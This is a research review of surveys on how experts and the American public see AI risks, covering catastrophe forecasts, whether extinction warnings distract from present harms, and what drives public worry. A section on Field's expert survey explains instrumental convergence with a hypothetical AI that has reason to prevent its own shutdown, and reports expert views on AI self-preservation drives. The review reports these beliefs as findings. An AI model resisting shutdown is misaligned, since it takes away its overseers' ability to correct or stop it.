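Existing harms could also reach the financial threshold. The team first set it at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after learning in a trial run that some dangers already cause more damage than that every year. Comments from the panel suggest that some experts added up losses over all five years. One doubted that affordable precautions could keep the cost of biased AI decisions below 20 billion dollars a year, or exactly 100 billion over five years. Counted this way, many unfair decisions about loans, jobs and insurance could add up to a catastrophe without any dramatic event.

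Other researchers use the word "catastrophe" much more strictly. The Forecasting Research Institute counted a loss of 100 billion dollars as a major harm event rather than a catastrophe. Axios reported that the Delphi experts saw a one-in-five chance of mass harm that could kill millions, which is misleading because the figure also includes outcomes in which nobody dies.

It would be another mistake to combine the 18 probabilities. If the dangers were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be:

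1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But the dangers are not independent. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability, and a race between companies would make several other dangers more likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the result this way and did not ask for a combined probability.

The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. Some members volunteered through a public form, and they rated the chance of catastrophe only for dangers in their own field, which people tend to take especially seriously. The results are good evidence that specialists in AI risk expect present harms to grow and new ones to appear, but weak evidence of how likely a disaster with mass deaths is, because the experts gave no separate figure for that.

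### What the public thinks of four statements

The most direct comparison for the American public comes from the second wave of Rethink Priorities' Pulse survey, in early 2025. About half of the respondents (2,818 people) rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3 (strong agreement). One statement was that AI poses significant danger, and another was that its development should speed up so that people can enjoy the benefits.

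The third statement, which the think tank calls "Ethics", expressed concern about problems such as biased algorithms and violations of privacy. Each respondent saw one of two versions. The plain version mentioned only these problems. The other, "Ethics over speculation", said these problems deserve attention more than speculative harms do.

| Statement | Average agreement (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|
| Ethics | 1.4 |
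| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculation | 1.0 |
| Speed up AI development | −0.3 |

Concern about bias and privacy was slightly more popular than the claim of significant danger, but support for it fell by 0.4 points when the statement contrasted it with speculative harms. If most Americans thought talk of future disasters was a distraction, the contrast should have increased support. Support could also have fallen simply because the longer statement gave people more to disagree with.

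People who agreed that AI poses significant danger also tended to agree with the ethics statement, even the version that plays down speculative harms. Rethink Priorities suspects that most of the public tends to worry about AI in general, whereas campaigners often specialise in one kind of danger and sometimes belittle the other.

The link between the two kinds of worry seems real, and not just a result of acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements whatever they say. That bias should also have made people who agreed with the statements about risk more likely to agree with faster development, but they were less likely to want it. The link does not mean that people give the two worries equal priority, because respondents could agree with both without having to choose between them.

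### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The claim that people worry more about AI's predicted dangers than its observed ones became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week after the editorial, *The Washington Post* quoted critics who accused people worried about extinction of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe and ignoring many others.

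The claim can mean that individuals lose interest in present harms when they hear about extinction, or that governments, newspapers and funders do. Researchers have thoroughly tested only the first. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. They ran the experiments in February, May and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results.

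The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat to humanity, another read about its immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely these harms are within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

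As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The table shows how the headlines changed ratings of immediate dangers, compared with the control group. If the headlines distracted people from these dangers, the numbers should be negative. A dash means the experiment did not include that rating.

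| Rating of immediate dangers | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five of the six numbers are positive. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, only the 0.18 rise in February was statistically significant. The 0.42 fall in May, the only result that supports the distraction claim, just missed the usual threshold for significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it, so the fall was probably due to chance, though a small effect of this kind remains possible.

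Participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is odd because hardly anything could be worse than extinction. Perhaps they rated both so high that the scale could not show the difference, or perhaps they did not picture extinction in detail.

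In the experiments, reading a few headlines didn't make people care less about present harms in the minutes afterward. The experiments didn't test the effect of years of such headlines. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard warnings about extinction, so any effect of the first warnings would be hard to detect. People can also rate every danger as serious, so a stricter test of distraction would make them choose, for example by dividing a fixed sum of money between research on bias and research on keeping advanced AI under control.

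### Attention, money and laws

Governments and newspapers have to choose which AI dangers to focus on. A parliamentary committee that spends its spring on superintelligence has less time for faulty benefit decisions, even if every member cares about both. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that predicted dangers distract individuals from observed ones, but it remains an open question whether predicted dangers draw regulation, funding and the choice of experts away from observed ones. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, economic and environmental harms.

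The argument about institutions needs several steps, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) checks each one. Critics say, for instance, that talk of extinction increases excitement about AI and investment in it, which draws attention away from present harms. This is true only if investment grew, talk of extinction caused the growth, and more investment leads people to neglect present harms. The second step looks weak because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

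Critics also suspect that technology companies talk about distant dangers to avoid questions about present ones. The paper replies that recent company communications show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, and that OpenAI's agreements with departing staff discouraged all criticism, not only criticism of present harms. But it concedes that executives who oppose regulation and promise to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms. Their lobbying would be the cause, and they could lobby in the same way without mentioning extinction.

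None of this rules out the possibility that institutions have been distracted. To find out, someone would have to compare how much money and legislative time went to present harms before and after the warnings of 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. Money and time might have grown for both kinds of danger, because a frightening prediction can bring new funding and people to the whole subject, or they might have grown for one at the other's expense. Until there is such a study, the claim that talk of extinction distracts governments is plausible but unproven.

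Observed and predicted dangers also call for some of the same measures. A law requiring companies to report serious failures of their AI systems can help people already harmed by a system and reveal early signs of something worse. Other measures compete for resources. A government with one team of specialists can't have it check welfare software for bias and test whether new models could help someone develop biological weapons at the same time.

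Some people who want action on extreme risks now think talking about extinction is a poor way to get it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not led to lasting public pressure, because people avoid thinking about death, find rapid growth hard to imagine and see no connection with their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about work, relationships and mental health. They are campaigners looking for effective messages, but that gives them little reason to exaggerate the weakness of a message many of their allies use.

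Their examples also suggest that people may care less about whether a danger has been observed than about whether it could reach them. A forecast that AI will replace an accountant within two years is a prediction, just like a forecast of extinction, but an accountant who reads both may well worry more about the first.

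## Why do experts and the public differ, and experts among themselves?

Fear of losing work to AI is much more common among the American public than among AI experts, who are also more hopeful about AI in general. The experts rate its risks about as highly as other people do, but expect much larger benefits. They disagree among themselves about whether future AI systems will remain tools that people can switch off.

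### Pew's paired surveys of 2024

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through conferences. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer. "Highly concerned" means extremely or very concerned.

| Answer | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51 | 15 |
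| More excited than concerned | 11 | 47 |
| AI will affect the United States positively over 20 years | 17 | 56 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24 | 76 |
| AI will improve how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 64 | 39 |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57 | 37 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66 | 70 |
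| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 55 | 57 |
| Worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60 | 56 |
| Little or no confidence that government will regulate AI well | 62 | 53 |

Experts and the public differ most, by 50 points or more, on AI's personal benefits and its effect on how people do their jobs. They almost agree on inaccurate information, bias and regulation. Only about one in ten in either group expected AI to be good for elections.

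People who expect AI to do a lot of good want it regulated as much as everyone else does. *What governs attitudes towards AI* offers a reason, based on surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. Expecting benefits made people more favourable to using AI but did not affect their views on how to govern it.

### Why hopeful experts forecast more harm

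In mid-2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, while the public's figure was 35 per cent. A few weeks earlier, most of the panel's experts had said that AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, so the panel is not simply gloomier than Pew's experts.

The two answers are compatible because Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while a forecast of harm leaves out the benefits. A doctor who prescribes a strong drug may expect worse side effects than the patient does and still be more confident that the treatment is worth having.

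In a study published in 2025, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard measured AI scientists and members of the American public separately, sorting each group into types by how likely they thought various risks and benefits were. The table gives the percentage of each group in each type, as O'Donovan and colleagues report it.

| Type | Risks | Benefits | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
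| Ambivalent | High | High | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Positive | Low | High | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Ambiguous | Middling | Middling | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 0.2 | 3.1 |

About half of each group saw high risks (50 per cent of scientists and 47 per cent of the public, combining the ambivalent and sceptical types). But 62 per cent of scientists saw high benefits, compared with 26 per cent of the public.

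Bao's (2022) dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the same survey of scientists and gives the ratings for each risk and benefit. In that survey, 2,352 scientists in the United States who had published on AI rated how likely ten consequences were, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). The scientists answered in March and April 2022, while the public's ratings come from 2,700 adults who answered in February and March 2020.

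| Consequence of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Better health for individuals | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Stronger US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Help against terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Greater national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Less bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Too much power for some people | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Workers losing jobs to automation | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Threats to personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
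| Worse inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| A change in what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The scientists' average for the five benefits is 4.8 and the public's is 3.9. For the five risks, both averages are 4.6.

The size of the gap in ambivalence between scientists and the public depends on how researchers define the types of attitude. In the dissertation, Bao classified the two groups separately and found ambivalent attitudes among 41 per cent of scientists and 29 per cent of the public. The scientists' share is almost the same as their later figure, but the public's share is eight points higher than its later figure.

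These ratings all predate ChatGPT, but the same pattern appears in later surveys. Disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime were the three harms researchers ticked most often in the 2024 UCL survey, and they were also the British public's top three in 2023. But O'Donovan and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers.

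Members of the public can be ambivalent too. In October 2025, 45 per cent of 2,519 American adults thought AI in science would make life better, and 70 per cent expected harmful unintended outcomes, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). These shares add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent expected both.

Ambivalence explains how experts can be hopeful and still expect serious harm. It doesn't explain why their forecast of a major harm event was almost twice the public's, since scientists and the public rated the risks in Bao's surveys about equally. Practice at forecasting may explain part of the gap. Superforecasters, most of whom have no special knowledge of AI, gave an even higher figure than the experts, 70 per cent. A skilled forecaster will notice that 50 deaths is a low threshold and that 2050 leaves plenty of time to reach it,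 while someone less used to such questions may picture a single spectacular disaster and think it unlikely.

### Do experts worry less because they know more?

O'Donovan and colleagues say it is a mistake to blame public mistrust of new technologies on ignorance, as scientists and policymakers have often done. If ignorance made people afraid of AI, experts should rate its risks much lower than the public does, but they don't. Americans had also heard much more about AI by 2025 than in 2023, but their concern did not fall.

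Knowledge better explains the gap in expected benefits. A researcher who works on medical scans sees uses of AI that most patients never hear about. But two people who know the same facts can still reach different verdicts. Brauner's team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked AI academics and members of the public about 71 short scenarios of AI's future (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*). The experts gave more weight to possible benefits than to hazards, according to PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*. Values also matter, and technical training would not necessarily change them. *What governs attitudes towards AI* found that people's attitudes depended on how individualist or egalitarian they were, how much they disliked risk in general and how sceptical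 they were of technology.

### Who gains and who loses

Many experts make a living from AI, so they have good reason to expect personal gains from it, and self-interest could make them more optimistic about its effects on everyone else too. If so, experts at companies should be more positive than those at universities, and on one question they are. In Pew Research Center's survey, 39 per cent of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60 per cent at universities. But this gap could also arise because company staff know more about what their employers do to make AI safe, or because people who distrust companies prefer to work at universities. In the UCL survey, experts at companies and universities named much the same worries, which counts against a strong effect of self-interest.

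The public's greater fear of job losses fits the idea that people worry when they expect to bear the losses themselves. But experts also expect job losses in some occupations. About three-quarters of each group told Pew they expected fewer cashiers, and 62 per cent of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. About half or more of each group expected fewer software engineers, an occupation close to many experts' own.

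Experts can expect heavy losses in particular occupations and still be less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall. They may be counting on new jobs elsewhere, or on AI changing most jobs without replacing the people who do them. But a 58-year-old cashier who cannot easily retrain could lose her income even if total employment stayed the same, so she and an economist could agree on every forecast and still feel differently about AI. A large majority of researchers in the UCL survey worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others.

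### Trust and the choice of career

Distrust of government can't explain much of the gap, because experts have little confidence in it either. The two groups differ by only 9 points on confidence in government, compared with 39 points on AI's expected effects on the country.

Trust in AI scientists is a more promising explanation. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, a paper by researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, compares American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences.

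Like the public, AI scientists expect AI to have unintended consequences. In Bao's 2022 survey, their agreement that AI applications would have such consequences averaged 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their agreement that society was prepared for AI's effects averaged only 2.1. The two groups may disagree about whether the people who build AI will be able to fix the problems it causes, but none of these surveys included that question for both groups.

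People also choose their careers. A student who thinks AI will do more harm than good is unlikely to spend years learning to build it, so a conference on AI will contain few such people even if working in the field changes nobody's mind. Pew's figures for men and women show that who enters the field can affect the result. Among experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to affect the country positively. The overall figure of 56 per cent implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. If half had been women, the figure would have been:

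0.5 × 63 + 0.5 × 36 ≈ 50 per cent

The shortage of women therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. The rest must have other causes, since even the female experts were more positive than men in the general public, of whom 22 per cent expected a positive effect. One cause could be attitudes that experts formed before they entered the field. Measuring the effect of those attitudes would require surveying students before they choose a subject and again after several years of work.

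### Are the people closest to AI less certain?

MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, argues that the people who build a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed, such as managers who rely on it or officials who pay for it. People who are hostile to the technology or to the institutions behind it are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the line starts high, dips and rises again, and the dip is the trough of the title.

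For example, an engineer who has spent months testing a chatbot remembers its strange answers. The sales manager has seen only the finished product and a good test score, so he promises customers it is reliable. A customer who has had bad experiences with the company doesn't believe him.

O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI with the phrase "distance lends enchantment", and conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. That is plausible, but their survey did not test it properly because it compared researchers only with the general public. The trough depends on a group in between, so they would also have had to survey investors, executives and civil servants who work with AI but do not develop it.

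Scientists can also be torn between AI's risks and benefits without being uncertain about them. They may be quite sure both that AI will cure diseases and that it will help dictators. In the 2025 segmentation, scientists were less likely than the public to have middling, ambiguous views, so by that measure their opinions seem clearer.

Bao's survey allows a rough comparison within science. Life scientists who use AI are one step removed from the computer scientists who develop its methods, so MacKenzie's theory suggests that they should be more confident in AI. Consistent with the theory, they rated the risks slightly lower than computer scientists did. But they also rated the benefits slightly lower, which doesn't fit the theory.

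### What divides AI scientists

Personal values also divide the scientists. Bao found that those with more conservative views on social and economic issues saw smaller risks and larger benefits, while those who followed political news closely saw larger risks. Scientists who had worked with colleagues from a wider range of fields saw smaller risks, the opposite of what Bao had expected. But even together with age, gender, research field and the other characteristics in the analysis, these influences accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in scientists' views of risk and 12 per cent in their views of benefit.

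Severin Field looked instead at what experts believe about AI itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports the answers of 111 people, mostly academic researchers, who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Field published the results in 2025 but did not say when people answered.

The survey found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who agreed that future systems will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the second, AI is an agent that people may be unable to control. Those who expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

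The clusters describe which beliefs tend to go together, but not every expert fits neatly into one of them. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want specialists to work on it.

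The experts were more evenly split on technical questions. Thirty-five per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51 per cent expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many disagreements about the probability of a catastrophe may therefore come from disagreements about what advanced AI will be like. If it is like a very good calculator, the main danger is how people use it, but if it pursues its own goals, it could be dangerous even when all its users mean well.

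### Does learning the arguments make experts worry?

Field also asked how well the experts knew four ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation. For example, a system told only to catalogue a library can't finish if someone switches it off. If it is capable enough to recognise this, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

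The paper's summary wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share of experts who had heard of the term. In the detailed results, 21 per cent is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. So at least 37 per cent, and probably more, had heard of it.

Experts who knew these ideas better tended to be more worried. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one. Squaring it shows how much of the variation in one answer goes with variation in the other:

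(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

The difference looks larger in another comparison. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the other experts.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research rather than because they disagree with it. That may be true of some, but people who are already worried may also seek out books and papers about the danger and learn the vocabulary from them. Choice of job could produce both familiarity and concern, because AI safety researchers have to know these terms and probably took the job because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey. There were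 only about ten of them, but their views were strong enough that they could account for a good part of the link between familiarity and concern.

Only about 10 per cent of the experts invited took part, and they may also differ from those who did not. If experts who knew the arguments mostly replied when they found them convincing and ignored the e-mail when they rejected them, familiarity with the arguments would be correlated with concern in the sample even if the two were unrelated among experts in general.

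More experts expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation than knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, so some had apparently reached a similar conclusion without much familiarity with the term. The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with some ideas from ordinary machine learning. It would be hasty to attribute either scepticism to ignorance of safety research or worry to ignorance of engineering.

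The survey did include an experiment that could in principle show cause and effect. Each expert read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three, including one by Stuart Russell, warned about the dangers of advanced technology. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Reading one short passage is also very different from months of study. A better test would offer a long course on AI safety to a large group of researchers, admit half of them at random, and ask both halves about their worries a year later.

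## What drives public worry?

Americans who rate AI's risks as high most often cite weaker human skills and relationships, false information and the difficulty of controlling AI. Since 2024, worry has grown most among young adults. Experiments show that a single text or talk can make people more negative about AI, at least for an hour or so. No published study seems to show that documented misbehaviour by AI systems has made the public more worried.

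Four kinds of evidence can help explain public worry about AI, and each supports only some conclusions. The reasons people give show what they connect with their worry, which may differ from what caused it. Comparisons between groups show who worries more, but not why. Randomised experiments can show that a message changed people's answers, though usually only in the minutes after they read it. The timing of a change in worry can rule out causes that came later, but it can seldom identify a single cause, because many other events happen in the same months.

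Suppose a teacher grows worried about AI over a year of alarming news. When a pollster asks why, she mentions pupils who let a chatbot write their essays, because she marked some that morning. Her answer is sincere, but her worry may have begun with the news.

### The reasons people give

In June 2025, Pew asked Americans to explain in their own words why they rated AI's risks for society as they did. Kennedy and colleagues sorted the replies of the 57 per cent who rated the risks as high or very high. A reply could fall into more than one category. The last column gives the shares as percentages of all adults.

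| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share of this group (%) | Share of all adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker human skills and connections | 27 | 15 |
| Harm to accurate information | 18 | 10 |
| Difficulty of controlling AI | 17 | 10 |
| Crime and other malicious uses | 11 | 6 |
| Job losses | 9 | 5 |

The most common reason people gave for worrying was that AI would make people lazy or less able to think for themselves. Respondents expressed similar worries in closed questions in the same survey, where 53 per cent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and 16 per cent expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, the figures were 50 and 5 per cent.

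Some people whose replies mentioned control may have been thinking of weak laws rather than of a system that resists being switched off. The example that Kennedy and colleagues print comes from a man in his sixties who thought society would be "too slow to regulate and control AI".

Later polls that asked about these two dangers directly found more worry about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting on its own. In September 2026, 52 per cent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

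Pew's replies come from a single round, so they can't show whether any of these reasons had become more common.

### How much of the worry is about jobs?

Few people in Pew's survey gave jobs as their main reason for worry, but in Gallup's surveys the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026. The share who believed AI does more harm than good also rose over that period, as it would if fear for jobs drove worry. But that share had fallen between 2023 and 2024, when expectations about jobs did not change.

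Fewer people fear for their own jobs, but that fear has also grown. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026. When YouGov (2026) asked in May how worried people were about the jobs they and their families depend on, the answers split almost evenly between "very worried", "somewhat worried", "slightly worried" and "not worried at all".

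Some people have a personal reason to worry. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, is most concerned about job losses, including his own, and pictures driverless trucks on the motorway day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the poll described in that article, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers, though respondents didn't have to choose between the two.

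When people must choose their main worry about AI from a list, the result depends on which options are listed. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29 per cent were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24 per cent about blackouts and 21 per cent about job losses. The two electricity options together drew 53 per cent. None of Pew's main categories in 2025 concerned electricity. Opposition to the data centres that run AI may have made electricity a common worry since then. In March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they opposed a data centre in their community, and 72 per cent of those opponents cited electricity costs. But the list may also have prompted some of the answers.

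### Women, men and income

Women worry more than men in nearly every survey that compares them. In March 2026, 44 per cent of women and 32 per cent of men told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found the same pattern in an opt-in sample of 1,330 American adults from May 2024. They asked about eight possible outcomes, such as a robot recommending cancer treatment or fake audio swaying an election, on a scale from 1 to 7. Women scored about a quarter of a point higher than men with similar age-independent traits, such as education, income, religiosity and experience with AI.

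Income matters most when the question is about personal gain. In April 2025, 30 per cent of Americans in households earning more than 200,000 dollars a year expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 59 per cent in households earning less than 50,000 dollars (Quinnipiac University, 2025). A year later, 31 per cent of the higher-income group and 40 per cent of the lower-income group were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of only nine points. Like the experts in Pew's survey, wealthy people may share many of the general worries and still expect AI to benefit them personally.

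### Have the parties moved apart?

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Palm and colleagues had also found no link between party and concern a year earlier.

By 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried than Republicans on several questions. In March, 49 per cent of Democrats and 28 per cent of Republicans told Quinnipiac that they were very concerned. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

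Part of this apparently sudden split comes from the questions. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited, while Quinnipiac asks how concerned they are. Adding those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals in Quinnipiac's poll to 89 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans, which halves the gap. Democrats may already have felt more strongly in 2025, but Pew's question would not have measured that.

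A question that YouGov repeated gives better evidence of a real change. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 the shares were 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives. The two surveys are three years apart, so they don't show when liberals became more worried.

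President Trump's opposition to slowing AI down is a likely reason, since people often judge a policy by who supports it. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the fall in Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. That trust fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop Gallup found in any political group.

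### Young adults

The national figures were steady from 2023 to 2026, but the figures for individual age groups changed greatly. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
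| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 16 points among people under 30 in the two years after 2024 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 in the three years after 2023. These changes largely cancelled out, so the total hardly changed. McClain and Park stress the rise among the young and don't discuss the fall.

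Gallup's figures, from a different question and a separate sample, confirm the rise. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI does more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 per cent in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 47 per cent in 2026. Chance can't explain the 20-point rise from 2024 to 2026. Even if each round had included only 300 young adults, two simple random samples of that size would seldom differ by more than about eight points.

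Worry among young Americans rose between 2024 and 2025, by eight points in Pew's series and nine in Gallup's, while both pollsters' national figures did not change. Either increase alone might be partly due to chance, but two independent samples are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by about the same amount.

Young adults explain only a small part of the national rise that followed. They make up about a fifth of American adults, and their share in Gallup's series rose by 11 points between 2025 and 2026. Their contribution to the total was:

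0.2 × 11 ≈ 2 percentage points

The total rose by eight points, so the other six came from people over 30.

Fear for jobs probably explains part of the change among the young, but something else must have contributed to the first part of it. Their view of AI had already begun to worsen by 2025, when they were still less likely than the average American to expect job losses. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent, and the share who expected more jobs fell from 14 to 5 per cent. McClain and Park found a similar rise in the share expecting fewer jobs over two years, from 61 to 73 per cent.

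One possible cause is what AI might do to people's minds and friendships. In June 2025, 61 per cent of under-30s expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42 per cent of people aged 65 and over. Young adults use chatbots more and many are still studying, so they may have seen such effects in themselves or their classmates. Distrust of companies may also be a cause. The share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose from 29 to 41 per cent in the year to May 2026, although this may be a result of the change rather than its cause.

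Not all polls find young people more pessimistic about AI. CBS News (2026) found in May 2026 that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses. In the same month, YouGov found that 45 per cent of under-30s thought AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of people aged 45 and over. But in March, Quinnipiac found that 81 per cent of the youngest generation expected fewer job opportunities, a higher share than in any older generation.

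The difference may come from how the polls sampled people, because YouGov, which also ran the CBS poll, uses opt-in samples. The probability samples of Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac deserve more weight on the trend among young people.

### Sixteen concerns and one general worry

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and free tools on reasoning, tested whether a person's background predicts how much they worry about AI. It asked 403 Americans recruited online to rate 16 concerns, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned") (Travis M., *Study Report*). About half saw only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples.

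Misinformation ranked highest of the sixteen concerns, followed by scams and manipulation, authoritarian governments using AI to control people, and then job losses. Every concern averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned") except the possibility that AI systems themselves might suffer.

This ranking covers only the items on the list. The list omitted the most common reason in Pew's open replies, that AI weakens people's own abilities. It also omitted data centres, the environment, children's access to unsuitable content and a financial crash after an AI bubble, as Travis M. acknowledges.

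He then used a regression, which estimates how much each trait adds to worry when the others stay the same. The traits were age, sex, education, income, class, politics, religion and self-rated knowledge of AI. Only being a woman and being spiritual made a detectable difference, and both effects were small. Together, the traits accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in people's average concern, so someone who knew them all could predict a stranger's worry only slightly better than by guessing the average.

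Some of the other 92 per cent is noise, because people answer carelessly or would choose differently the next day. With 403 volunteers, the study could also miss modest effects that larger surveys detect, such as the gap between the parties.

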